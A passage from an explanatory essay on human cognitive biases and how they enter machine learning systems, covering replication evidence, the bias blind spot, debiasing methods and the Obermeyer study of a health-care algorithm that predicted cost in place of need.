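The proposal can be tested. If it is right, biases based on the same belief should tend to occur in the same people, and a technique that weakens belief-consistent processing should reduce all 17 biases. The obvious candidate is to "consider the opposite", or deliberately look for reasons why one's view might be wrong. Earlier experiments found that this reduces confirmation bias, anchoring and hindsight bias (the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened). Oeberst and Imhoff offer their account for discussion and accept that other factors may contribute. Simon and Read (2023) propose a rival account in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, tracing a range of biases to a different common principle, coherence-based reasoning.

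Another proposal, from Hilbert (2012) in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, is that random errors in memory could produce at least eight known biases without any influence from beliefs. They include conservatism, which makes people's estimates less extreme than the evidence warrants, and illusory correlation, which is seeing a relationship that isn't there.

Noise can cause a bias. Suppose a moderator reads 100 comments, of which 90 are acceptable and 10 abusive, and later misremembers one in ten of each kind. Nine acceptable comments become abusive in memory and one abusive comment becomes acceptable, so the moderator remembers 82 acceptable and 18 abusive. Every comment was equally likely to be misremembered, but there were more acceptable ones to get wrong. Averaging the memories of a thousand such moderators would still give about 18 abusive comments. Noise averages out when errors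 are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it, as with the journey times, but here they are more likely to raise the number of comments remembered as abusive.

For a checker, the practical difference between the proposals is the remedy each one suggests. Considering the opposite might help a tester who favours good news, but a moderator with a poor memory needs a written log instead.

### Which entries hold up

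Some of the best-known biases have held up when large studies repeated the original experiments with new participants. Anchoring is among the strongest, with an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw a high anchor gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw a low anchor about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if anchoring had no effect.

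The framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same options are described differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72 per cent chose that programme. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, 22 per cent chose it.

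Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated this experiment and 12 others in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The framing effect appeared again, at about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half its original size. The anchoring effects were larger than in the original study. The sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it, also appeared, but at only about 0.3 standard deviations. The two experiments that tested whether a brief glimpse of a flag or of money would shift people's political or social attitudes found no effect.

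Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, has also replicated well. It holds that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more than equal gains. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the original questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, though often with smaller effects.

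Other famous entries rest on much weaker evidence. The "hungry judge effect" comes from a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to its starting level after a food break. Critics soon pointed out that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that part of the drop could also arise if judges avoided starting long cases shortly before a break, because favourable rulings took longer. The study remains a poor basis for claims about tired or hungry raters. A developer who wants to know whether raters get harsher during a shift can put the comments in random order and compare the early labels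 with the late ones.

The backfire effect, in which a correction supposedly strengthens the false belief it targets, has even weaker support. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that backfired.

A bias that replicates in a survey may still not appear at work. Dimara and colleagues note that most experiments on cognitive bias use written puzzles with very little or no data. The few studies that used charts give mixed results. One confirmed the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes people's choice between the other two. The effect appeared even when participants read the charts correctly. In another study, participants explored a set of Twitter posts and then estimated a quantity. An anchor changed their estimates when shown as a number, but not when shown as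 a chart.

### Whether the biases are errors

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many supposed biases are sensible responses to uncertainty, or appear only because the experimenter chose a questionable standard. His dispute with Kahneman and Tversky centred on their test question about a fictional woman called Linda.

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as bright, outspoken and deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85 per cent of respondents chose the second option. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

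Gigerenzer objected that probability theory may not apply here. On one respected view, a probability describes how often something happens in a long series of cases, so there is no probability that a single woman is a bank teller. "Probable" also has everyday meanings, such as "plausible", that don't follow the rules of probability. Participants may therefore have given a reasonable answer to a slightly different question. The objection is stronger because many people stop making the error when asked about numbers of people, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers.

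Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that they had already reported the benefit of asking for counts instead of percentages. In their 1983 paper, participants estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Sixty-five per cent made the error of giving the second group a higher percentage than the first. When participants estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25 per cent made the same error.

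But frequencies don't always remove the error. In the same paper, people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and typically said about 13. Others estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and typically said about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. Both questions ask only for a count, so the result can't be explained by the meaning of "probable" or by doubts about whether probability applies to single cases.

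Kahneman and Tversky also argued that judgements about single cases can be held to a standard. We may not be able to give a patient's exact chance of survival, but the patient is surely less likely to die within a week than within a year. Judgements that contradict this are wrong on any view of probability. Their argument seems right, and it matters for machine learning because people use predictions to decide about one applicant or patient at a time.

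Gigerenzer's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. He considers explanations such as "people judge by resemblance" too vague to be proved wrong. He also argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones when information is scarce. In an experiment he ran with Daniel Goldstein, students judged which of two cities had more people, and they did better on foreign cities than on those in their own country. With foreign cities, they could assume, usually correctly, that a city they had never heard of was the smaller one. They couldn't use this rule for cities in their own country because they had heard of nearly all of them. The biased method was more accurate, as it was with the estimate multiplied by 0.8.

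The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Tversky and Kahneman wrote from the start that heuristics usually work well. Dimara and colleagues think the truth probably lies in between. They note that a ruler can settle whether someone has misjudged the length of a line, but no such instrument exists for most cognitive biases, because they are judged against a theory of rational choice that not everyone accepts.

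Someone checking whether a system is unbiased can avoid much of this dispute. Oeberst and Imhoff distinguish observing that people's judgements shift from concluding that the shift is irrational, and the check usually needs only the observation. If raters mark the same comment as more abusive when they know which party its author supports, their labels can't be used as evidence that an abuse filter ignores party, even if the raters have good reasons for judging the comment differently.

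### NIST's selection

The National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a shorter list for people who work on AI. In it, Schwartz and colleagues, who divide AI bias into systemic, statistical and human bias, split human bias into individual and group biases and name about two dozen in all. The individual biases include anchoring, availability, confirmation bias, implicit bias (attitudes that affect people without their noticing) and the streetlight effect (searching only where it is easiest to look). Several concern people who work with machines, such as automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system closely because they trust it. The group biases include the sunk cost effect and groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree suppresses criticism.

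This list suits machine learning better than the general catalogue because it includes errors people make when they label data or supervise software. It also puts human bias beside the other two types, so a team is less likely to blame psychology for everything. If a bank's old records contain few loans to women because the bank used to turn women down, the cause is systemic, and training today's staff to think more clearly won't change the records.

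But the list doesn't rank biases by strength of evidence. Schwartz and colleagues drew their categories from earlier academic classifications and discussions with specialists, and they describe the entries as prominent risks, not a complete set. Their chart of the list omits base-rate neglect, the error of the people who read about Dick, although it directly affects how moderators interpret flags. The chart includes the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overestimate their ability, which some researchers attribute partly to a statistical artefact. A team that used only this chart would miss an important bias and might spend time on a doubtful one.

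### Attempts to match biases to stages of development

Several researchers have tried to identify where in development each bias causes harm. Vakali and Tantalaki link four heuristics to seven types of AI bias. The heuristics are judging by resemblance, availability, anchoring, and affect, or relying on one's feelings about the options. One of the seven AI biases is representation bias, in which a dataset lacks the diversity of the population.

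Developers are said to have trained face recognition on pictures from rich countries because they assumed these were typical of the world, and because the pictures were easy to get. Both explanations are plausible, but the skewed dataset doesn't show that either is true. A team might know that its pictures are unrepresentative and use them because it can't afford others. A warning about mental shortcuts could help a team that wrongly assumed its pictures were typical, but it wouldn't help a team that already knew they weren't.

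*Human Cognitive Bias Mitigation Approaches to Fairness*, by Surles, Noteboom and El-Gayar, is a more systematic review of the published evidence. Their search returned 2,107 results, of which 19 studies met their criteria. They classified each study by the cognitive biases it seemed to address and by one or more of nine places where bias can enter, such as the training data or the interpretation of results. Most of the work concerned data preparation and model training, and little of it dealt with what happens afterwards.

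The paper's main conclusion is that "no robust research exists" to connect human cognitive biases with machine learning, and its own matching of techniques to biases illustrates the difficulty. None of the following three techniques examines anyone's judgement. The paper lists a method for filling in missing values under availability bias, although in psychology availability refers to what people can easily recall, not to whether data are available. It lists a method that gives some training examples more weight than others under confirmation bias, although the method corrects an imbalance in the data regardless of what anyone believed. A single study, on adjusting a model in anticipation of changes in its data, appears in five of the nine places, under headings that include overconfidence, framing and anchoring.

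The review also accepted only studies that reported reducing a bias, so a developer can't use it to learn how common each bias is or how often attempts to reduce it fail. Surles and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the link between the lists of biases and machine learning "tenuous at best" and warn that their classification may contain errors.

Experiments on the people who do the work would give better evidence. To find out whether a model's suggested scores anchor its raters, a developer could randomly give half of them the real suggestion for each comment and the other half a suggestion two points higher. If the second group's scores average 0.8 points higher, the raters have adopted 40 per cent of the added two points. Unlike a general list of biases, this experiment would establish the cause and size of the problem for those raters on that task.

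### A working shortlist

A bias is worth checking for if experiments have found it repeatedly, if people at some stage of a system's development perform the kind of task in which it appears, and if it would leave an observable sign. The twelve below meet these conditions reasonably well. The large replications described above support anchoring, framing and the sunk cost effect, and many separate experiments support each of the others. The link between each bias and a stage of development is mostly an inference from the task, for the reasons Surles and colleagues give.

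Most of the signs can have causes other than bias. For example, testers may recheck bad results because faulty equipment causes bad results more often than good ones. A sign is a reason to investigate. Where the table describes a comparison between groups of people, assigning people to the groups at random will rule out many of the other causes.

| Bias | Stage that it can affect | Sign that would reveal it |
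|---|---|---|
| Availability | Target and data | The team's list of possible harms resembles recent news more than its own record of complaints |
| Sunk cost effect | Target and data | The team defends a poor target by pointing to the money already spent on labels |
| Anchoring | Labels and ratings | Raters' scores move towards a suggested score that someone has deliberately altered |
| Hindsight bias | Labels and ratings | Raters who know how a case ended describe the early warning signs as clearer than raters who don't |
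| Illusory truth effect | Labels and ratings | Raters accept a false statement more often if they saw it in an earlier task |
| Confirmation bias | Tests | Testers recheck disappointing results but accept good ones straight away |
| Overconfidence | Tests | Of the claims that staff were 90 per cent sure of, far fewer than 90 per cent prove true |
| Planning fallacy | Tests | Earlier work repeatedly overruns, and the team cuts the time for bias tests to keep the launch date |
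| Framing effect | Tests and use of the output | People approve a system described as 90 per cent accurate and reject the same system described as 10 per cent wrong |
| Base-rate neglect | Use of the output | Moderators trust a flag equally on a site where abuse is common and on one where it is rare |
| Automation bias | Use of the output | People make more mistakes when the system gives a wrong answer than when they work without it |
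| Bias blind spot | Every stage, including the check itself | Most reviewers rate themselves as less biased than the average reviewer |

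## How much doubt a long list of biases justifies

People often argue, without testing for any specific bias, that humans have so many known biases that no system they build could be free of them. The careful version of this argument has four steps.

1. Human judgement is open to many biases.
2. People shape a machine learning system at many points, from the choice of target to the use of the output.
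3. The developers have checked for only a few of those biases.
4. Developers who call the system "free of bias" are therefore claiming more than anyone has checked.

The second step is true even when nobody deliberately labels a system's training data. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, point out that many algorithms infer what users want from their behavior, so they infer wrongly when psychological biases affect users' decisions. Someone who means to read the news but keeps opening celebrity gossip will get more gossip. The third step is true of nearly every developer, since hardly anyone could carry out 616 checks.

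The four steps support a conclusion about what the developers know. They don't show that the system must be biased, though many people conclude that it must. A simple model shows how much this further conclusion depends on guesswork.

### A model of the argument

Suppose that k biases could affect a system, and that each has the same probability, p, of having an effect large enough to matter for the claim that the system is unbiased. If the biases are independent, the probability that none of them has such an effect is (1 − p)^k.

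| Chance that each bias leaves a trace | 6 biases | 12 biases | 20 biases | 100 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 1% | almost 0% |

The values of p here are invented for illustration. If p is 5 per cent for each of 100 independent biases, the system has a 0.6 per cent chance of having none of them. But if those biases come from only six shared causes, an assumption similar to Oeberst and Imhoff's proposal, the chance rises to 74 per cent.

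A shared cause is probably more likely to leave a trace in the system than a single bias is, because it can act in more ways. Even that comparison, then, probably overstates the chance that the developer is right. If each of the six causes has a 20 per cent chance of leaving a trace, the chance that none of them does is only 26 per cent.

The assumption that biases occur independently matters just as much. Take 20 biases with a 5 per cent chance each. If they always occurred together, the chance of no trace would be 95 per cent. If no two occurred together, their chances would add up to 20 × 5 = 100 per cent, and the chance of no trace would be zero. The same list and the same p can therefore give any chance of no trace from 0 to 95 per cent. Real biases probably tend to occur together, since a team in a hurry is prone to several at once, so the 36 per cent in the table, which assumes independence,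 may be too low.

The model is more useful for showing what checks achieve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems carry a trace of a given bias, and a check finds 80 per cent of traces and never raises a false alarm. The check finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10, so about 1 per cent of the 960 systems that pass still carry a trace. If a system passes a check like this for all 20 biases, the chance that it carries no trace of any of them rises from 36 to 81 per cent. If the developer runs only five of the checks and the system passes them, the chance rises to 44 per cent, which is a poor basis for announcing that the system has no bias.

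### Objections to the argument

A list of biases doesn't give their sizes or directions. Twenty biases that each change a false positive rate by a hundredth of a percentage point do less harm than one that changes it by 5 points. The word "material" in the model doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide how large an effect matters. The list is therefore not evidence that a system favours a particular group. This doesn't help the developers much, though, since without testing they don't know the sizes or directions either.

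Biases can also cancel out. One habit might make raters harsher towards a group's comments while another makes them more lenient. Suppose each of 20 biases moves the group's average score by one point, up or down with equal probability and independently of the others. The average squared total is 20, so a typical total is √20, or about 4.5 points. That is far less than 20 points but still more than any single bias produces. The biases cancel exactly only about 18 per cent of the time. Even when they cancel across all comments, they may leave errors within particular kinds of comment, as with the delivery times in town and country. A developer who thinks the biases cancel should measure the total.

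Another objection is that a long list of biases can be made to fit any result, since it may include opposites such as optimism and pessimism bias. If a critic would blame bias whether a filter flagged one dialect more often, less often or equally often, none of those results supports the critic's claim. The objection does not apply to a critic who named one bias and its direction before seeing the result.

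Defenders of a system often reply that the usual alternative is a human decision maker with the same biases. Suppose a company's managers wrongly reject 12 per cent of good applicants from one group and 4 per cent from another, while its software wrongly rejects 6 and 4 per cent. The managers' gap is 8 percentage points and the software's is 2, so a company that cares about this gap has a good reason to use the software. If it has tested both on comparable applicants, it can say that the software is less biased than its managers by this measure, but it can't say that the software is unbiased, because a 2-point gap remains.

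The comparison also has to allow for scale. The biases of fifty different managers partly offset one another, but a single model applies the same biases to every applicant. In Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, Carey Morewedge, who studies bias there, says that algorithms learn the biases in human decisions and spread them at scale. But software is easier to examine. A checker can run the two-name CV test on it, whereas a manager might remember the first CV when reading the second.

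The list justifies doubt about blanket claims and gives a checker a plan for testing. It does not justify a finding that any given system is biased, and it does little to weaken a narrow, well-supported claim. If an outside laboratory has found that two error rates differ by less than a factor of 1.5 between women and men, a critic has to explain how a particular bias could have distorted that test, not just point out that psychologists have named 154 biases.

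### Why sincere assurances add little

Most developers who call their system unbiased probably believe it. Their belief is weak evidence, because people are much worse at seeing bias in themselves than in others. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) named this tendency and tested it in several ways.

They began by describing eight biases to 24 Stanford students, using neutral words such as "tendency". The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. Their ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students might be less biased than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students' ratings averaged 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the average classmate. If they had all judged themselves and the class correctly,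 the two figures would have been equal, because a class's average is the average of its members.

That gap was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The students also did not rate themselves less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or the planning fallacy, all of which people eventually notice in themselves. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport thought themselves less prone than others to biases that are hard to notice, but about equally prone to those that are easy to notice. Larger replications have since found a gap for the noticeable failings too, though a smaller one.

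In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and were asked how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said they had rated themselves too high, while 63 per cent stood by their ratings and 13 per cent said they had rated themselves too low. Some were surely right not to lower their ratings, since many people in any group are better than average, but it is unlikely that three-quarters of the 79 were.

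The last study gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid. Students in those pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 on average and on themselves at 3.57. Nearly all of the difference came from the students told they had done well, who rated their partners at 5.00 and themselves at 3.67. A developer whose product has just passed a test is in much the same position when a critic disputes the test.

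The usual explanation is that people judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their actions. Morewedge gives the example of an all-male conference panel. The organiser remembers choosing speakers without thinking about gender and concludes that gender played no part. The audience sees only the panel and suspects it did. The organiser's memory may be accurate, but it would not include a bias that worked without their awareness.

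Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among other forensic experts but found much less of it in their own judgements.

Mandel and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 1,057 people and 18 biases, and found the blind spot for every bias. They suspect, however, that part of it comes from how researchers ask the question. Participants first read that people in general show a bias, and may then rate the average person as biased simply because they have just read this. The description gives them no definite information about themselves. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated other people above the middle of the scale on average, while 50 per cent rated themselves above it. Ratings of other people also varied less, as one would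 expect if participants were repeating what they had read.

This criticism makes the size of the blind spot uncertain, but it doesn't make assurances more reliable. An assurance is useful only if people who consider themselves less biased are less biased, and there is little sign that they are. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier studies found little or no relation between recognising a particular bias in oneself and committing it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the same research, only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than the average person.

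People also misjudge what has influenced them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, but the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

A developer's sincere assurance that a system is unbiased can be weak evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of developers with an unbiased system would sincerely call it unbiased, and so would 90 per cent of developers with a biased one. Someone who puts the chance that a system is unbiased at 36 per cent should multiply the odds by 95/90 after hearing the assurance, which raises the chance to 37 per cent. The developer's records of what the team tested and found could change the odds much more.

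### Seeing bias in an algorithm

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People saw more bias in decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them, even if the decisions were their own. Developers may therefore not have the same blind spot about software that learned from their decisions.

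In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and the host's name, which was distinctively African American or white. Participants then read about research showing that a host's race can affect such ratings. Finally, they looked at a set of ratings and judged, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that this bias had influenced those ratings.

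| What participants saw | Who they thought had made the ratings |
|---|---|
| Their own ratings | Themselves |
| Their own ratings | An algorithm |
| Their own ratings | Another person |
| The ratings of an algorithm trained on their choices | An algorithm |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most because the ratings were identical and only the supposed source differed. Participants saw more bias when they thought the source was an algorithm, but they saw about as much bias in algorithms' decisions as in other people's. Experiments on age, gender and attractiveness gave similar results, and the people with the largest blind spots about themselves showed the largest difference.

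To test whether participants saw the bias in their own ratings but didn't want to admit it, the researchers offered some of them a cash bonus if their judgement matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions. The difference remained. Morewedge describes another result in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants were more willing to see the influence of race in an algorithm's ratings than in their own, but equally willing to see the influence of star ratings, which people aren't ashamed of using. This suggests that self-protection is part of the explanation, along with the different evidence people use to judge themselves.

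In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought an algorithm had produced the ratings, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result. This suggests that a company could cheaply train a simple model on its managers' past decisions and ask the managers to look for bias in the model.

The finding also weakens the case of critics of algorithms. If the same decisions look more biased when people attribute them to software, then reviewers seeing bias in a system is weak evidence that it is more biased than they are. The participants had just read which bias to look for, so the experiments don't show that people would notice an unfamiliar bias unprompted. They also don't show that people distrust algorithms in general. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* cites several studies in which people considered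 algorithms more objective than humans. The two findings are compatible, because someone can think that software is fairer than most people but less fair than they are themselves.

### What reduces bias in people

Learning about biases is the easiest remedy, but it can make matters worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, warned in his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* that people use such knowledge mainly against their opponents. He recalled telling his mother that experts are often wrong when they feel almost certain. He quickly added that she should apply this to her own opinions too, but she was delighted and planned to use it all the time.

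Yudkowsky also cited research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people who knew more about politics were more prone to pick holes in arguments they disliked, apparently because they had more material to use against them. He based his claim about how people use lists of biases on experience rather than measurement, but it fits Mandel and colleagues' finding that people who did better on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was only 0.20, so test scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in blind spot size.

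A critic of hiring software applies doubt selectively if they blame the auditors' confirmation bias when an audit finds no difference between groups, but accept without question an audit that finds one.

Telling people to be unbiased doesn't seem to help much. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants told to be as objective as possible still preferred the study that agreed with them, and their views became more extreme. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Unlike a general appeal for fairness, this version of considering the opposite addresses the step where the error happens, and it largely removed the bias.

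Training can help as well. Scopelliti and colleagues tested whether it reduces the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. They randomly assigned 297 people to read either an unrelated article or one that described the error, gave examples and explained how to correct it. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to detect the error. The researchers estimated that those who had read about the error made it about 30 per cent less often.

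The article had no significant effect on people whose blind spot was larger than about 2.5 points on a 7-point scale. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to training, because people who don't think they are biased see no reason to change. But these people may also have had less to gain from the training. In their data, among people who read the unrelated article, those with larger blind spots made fewer errors, and among people who read the relevant one, the size of the blind spot made almost no difference.

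A different experiment gives better evidence that the blind spot makes people less open to correction. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects, showed them another person's guess and let them revise their answers. On average, people with small blind spots moved 22 per cent of the way towards the other guess, and people with large ones moved 16 per cent. The difference is small, and both groups mostly ignored the advice. A company that hires an outside reviewer should therefore decide in advance which findings will oblige it to act.

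Blinding removes the information that could bias a judgement instead of asking people to resist it. *Blinding to circumvent human biases* (Hertwig, 2023) considers its use for individuals, institutions and algorithms. The best-known example is orchestras putting a screen between musicians and judges at auditions. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse found in 2000 that screens made women about 50 per cent more likely to advance from some preliminary rounds. However, their estimates were imprecise, and in semi-final rounds screens seemed to make women less likely to advance.

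Blinding can also do harm. When Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon tested anonymous CVs in France, the participating firms became less likely to interview applicants from minorities. The firms had volunteered, and they may have made allowances for disadvantaged applicants when they could identify them. Anyone who introduces blinding should therefore measure its effect, which requires a record of each applicant's group that the decision-makers can't see.

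The people who check a system can use blinding too. A company can present the software's decisions and its managers' decisions in the same format, so that reviewers judge both without knowing which is which. It can also replace the names of the groups in its test results with letters until the testers have decided which batches of data are sound. This prevents testers from rejecting data because the result is bad for the product.

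## Checking how the target and the data were chosen

Hiding group names from testers protects a test, but a team makes some of its most important decisions before it has anything to test. It decides what to predict, what to measure as a stand-in for it, whose records to learn from and which records to leave out. A later test can easily miss a bias in these decisions if it relies on the same stand-in and the same kind of records. In the journey time example, fresh estimates from the same biased people made a biased model look accurate.

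### Predicting cost instead of need

In the 2010s, many US health systems used commercial software to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

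The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs, to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, but the people using it treated it as a measure of need.

Sicker patients usually cost more, so the two measures are closely related. But among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

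To see how the bias arises in a simplified case, suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in white patients and $1,600 in Black patients, who get less care for it. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, because both will cost $8,000. For any proposed target, a checker can therefore ask who would be poorly served even if the system predicted it perfectly.

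The usual precautions would not have caught the problem, because the algorithm did not use race as an input and was well calibrated for cost. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The manufacturer could truthfully have said that a score meant the same thing for both groups in terms of cost.

To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at that cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

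Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

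| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and sick patients reasonably well, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy could have defended any of them. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

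After seeing the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new target was still imperfect, because a count of known conditions can also understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor and may have undiagnosed illnesses.

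### Whether the designers made a cognitive error

In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick coined the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a harder one, usually without noticing. For example, people who were asked how likely Dick was to be an engineer seem to have judged how much he sounded like one. The health-care algorithm looks similar, because its designers needed to measure patients' need for care and used a measure of cost instead.

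This is only an analogy. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the algorithm's behaviour, not its designers' reasoning, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The designers may well have chosen cost deliberately, since the programme was partly meant to save money, insurance claims record costs accurately, and no single number captures a person's health. Other developers made the same choice, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

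Design documents can help show whether a team chose its target deliberately. If it did, it should be able to produce a page that names what it cares about, lists the stand-ins it considered and explains what each would miss. If the wording changes from "high-need patients" to "high-cost patients" without explanation, the team may not have noticed the switch. Patients are no better off if the choice was deliberate, so either way the team should train models on several targets and compare the results by group.

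The sunk cost effect can lead a team to keep a poor target. A checker can ask whether the team would choose the same target if it were starting today. Changing the target may waste less earlier work than people fear. The manufacturer's improved version kept the same patients, inputs and training process and changed only what the model predicted.

Groupthink is harder to detect. An industry-wide habit of predicting cost doesn't prove it, because the designers may not have had any doubts to suppress. Minutes that record objections and the replies to them are reassuring. If the minutes contain no objections, a checker can ask each team member privately which target they would have chosen. If all five members of a team agreed in the meeting but name three different targets in private, they probably didn't discuss the question properly.

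### Whose records to use and what to leave out

Availability bias can influence the choice of records, but so can a tight budget, as with the face pictures from rich countries. A list of the sources the team considered, written before it chose, helps to distinguish the two. A checker should also compare the people in the records with the people the system will judge. For instance, the hospital's data covered only insured patients, so a model that predicted their health well might still misjudge people without insurance.

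Records of past decisions have a further gap, because they often show outcomes only for people whom somebody accepted. If a bank refused all 1,000 applicants from one district, it has no evidence about whether they would have repaid. If its loan officers were inconsistent and approved 50 of them, of whom 45 repaid, a model can learn that the district is a better risk than the officers thought. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, develops this idea formally and finds that noise in human decisions can help an algorithm overcome the bias in them. The conditions for removing the bias completely are extreme, however, and Cowgill considers a reduction more plausible. (The 50 successful applicants may also have been unusually good ones.)

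Confirmation bias can affect which records a team discards. Suppose a hospital drops patients with gaps in their insurance. The rule doesn't mention race, but it removes 300 of 6,000 white patients (5 per cent) and 150 of 1,000 Black patients (15 per cent). A checker should ask for these counts and for the date of the rule. If the team started looking for faulty records only after a disappointing result, it should search the records it kept just as carefully. *Cognitive Biases* (Adepoju and Adepoju, 2025), a review for software developers, mentions decision logs as a defence against confirmation bias. A dated log would show whether the team made the rule before or after it saw the result.

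Leaving out race or sex, a common precaution, doesn't remove bias from the other inputs. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a *Nature* comment in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of a parole algorithm. Its developers might remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number can reflect biased policing. Developers who insist on unbiased inputs may have to discard nearly everything. They should at least keep each person's group in a separate file, because the analysis that exposed the health-care algorithm's bias required that information.

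### Learning from quick, automatic behaviour

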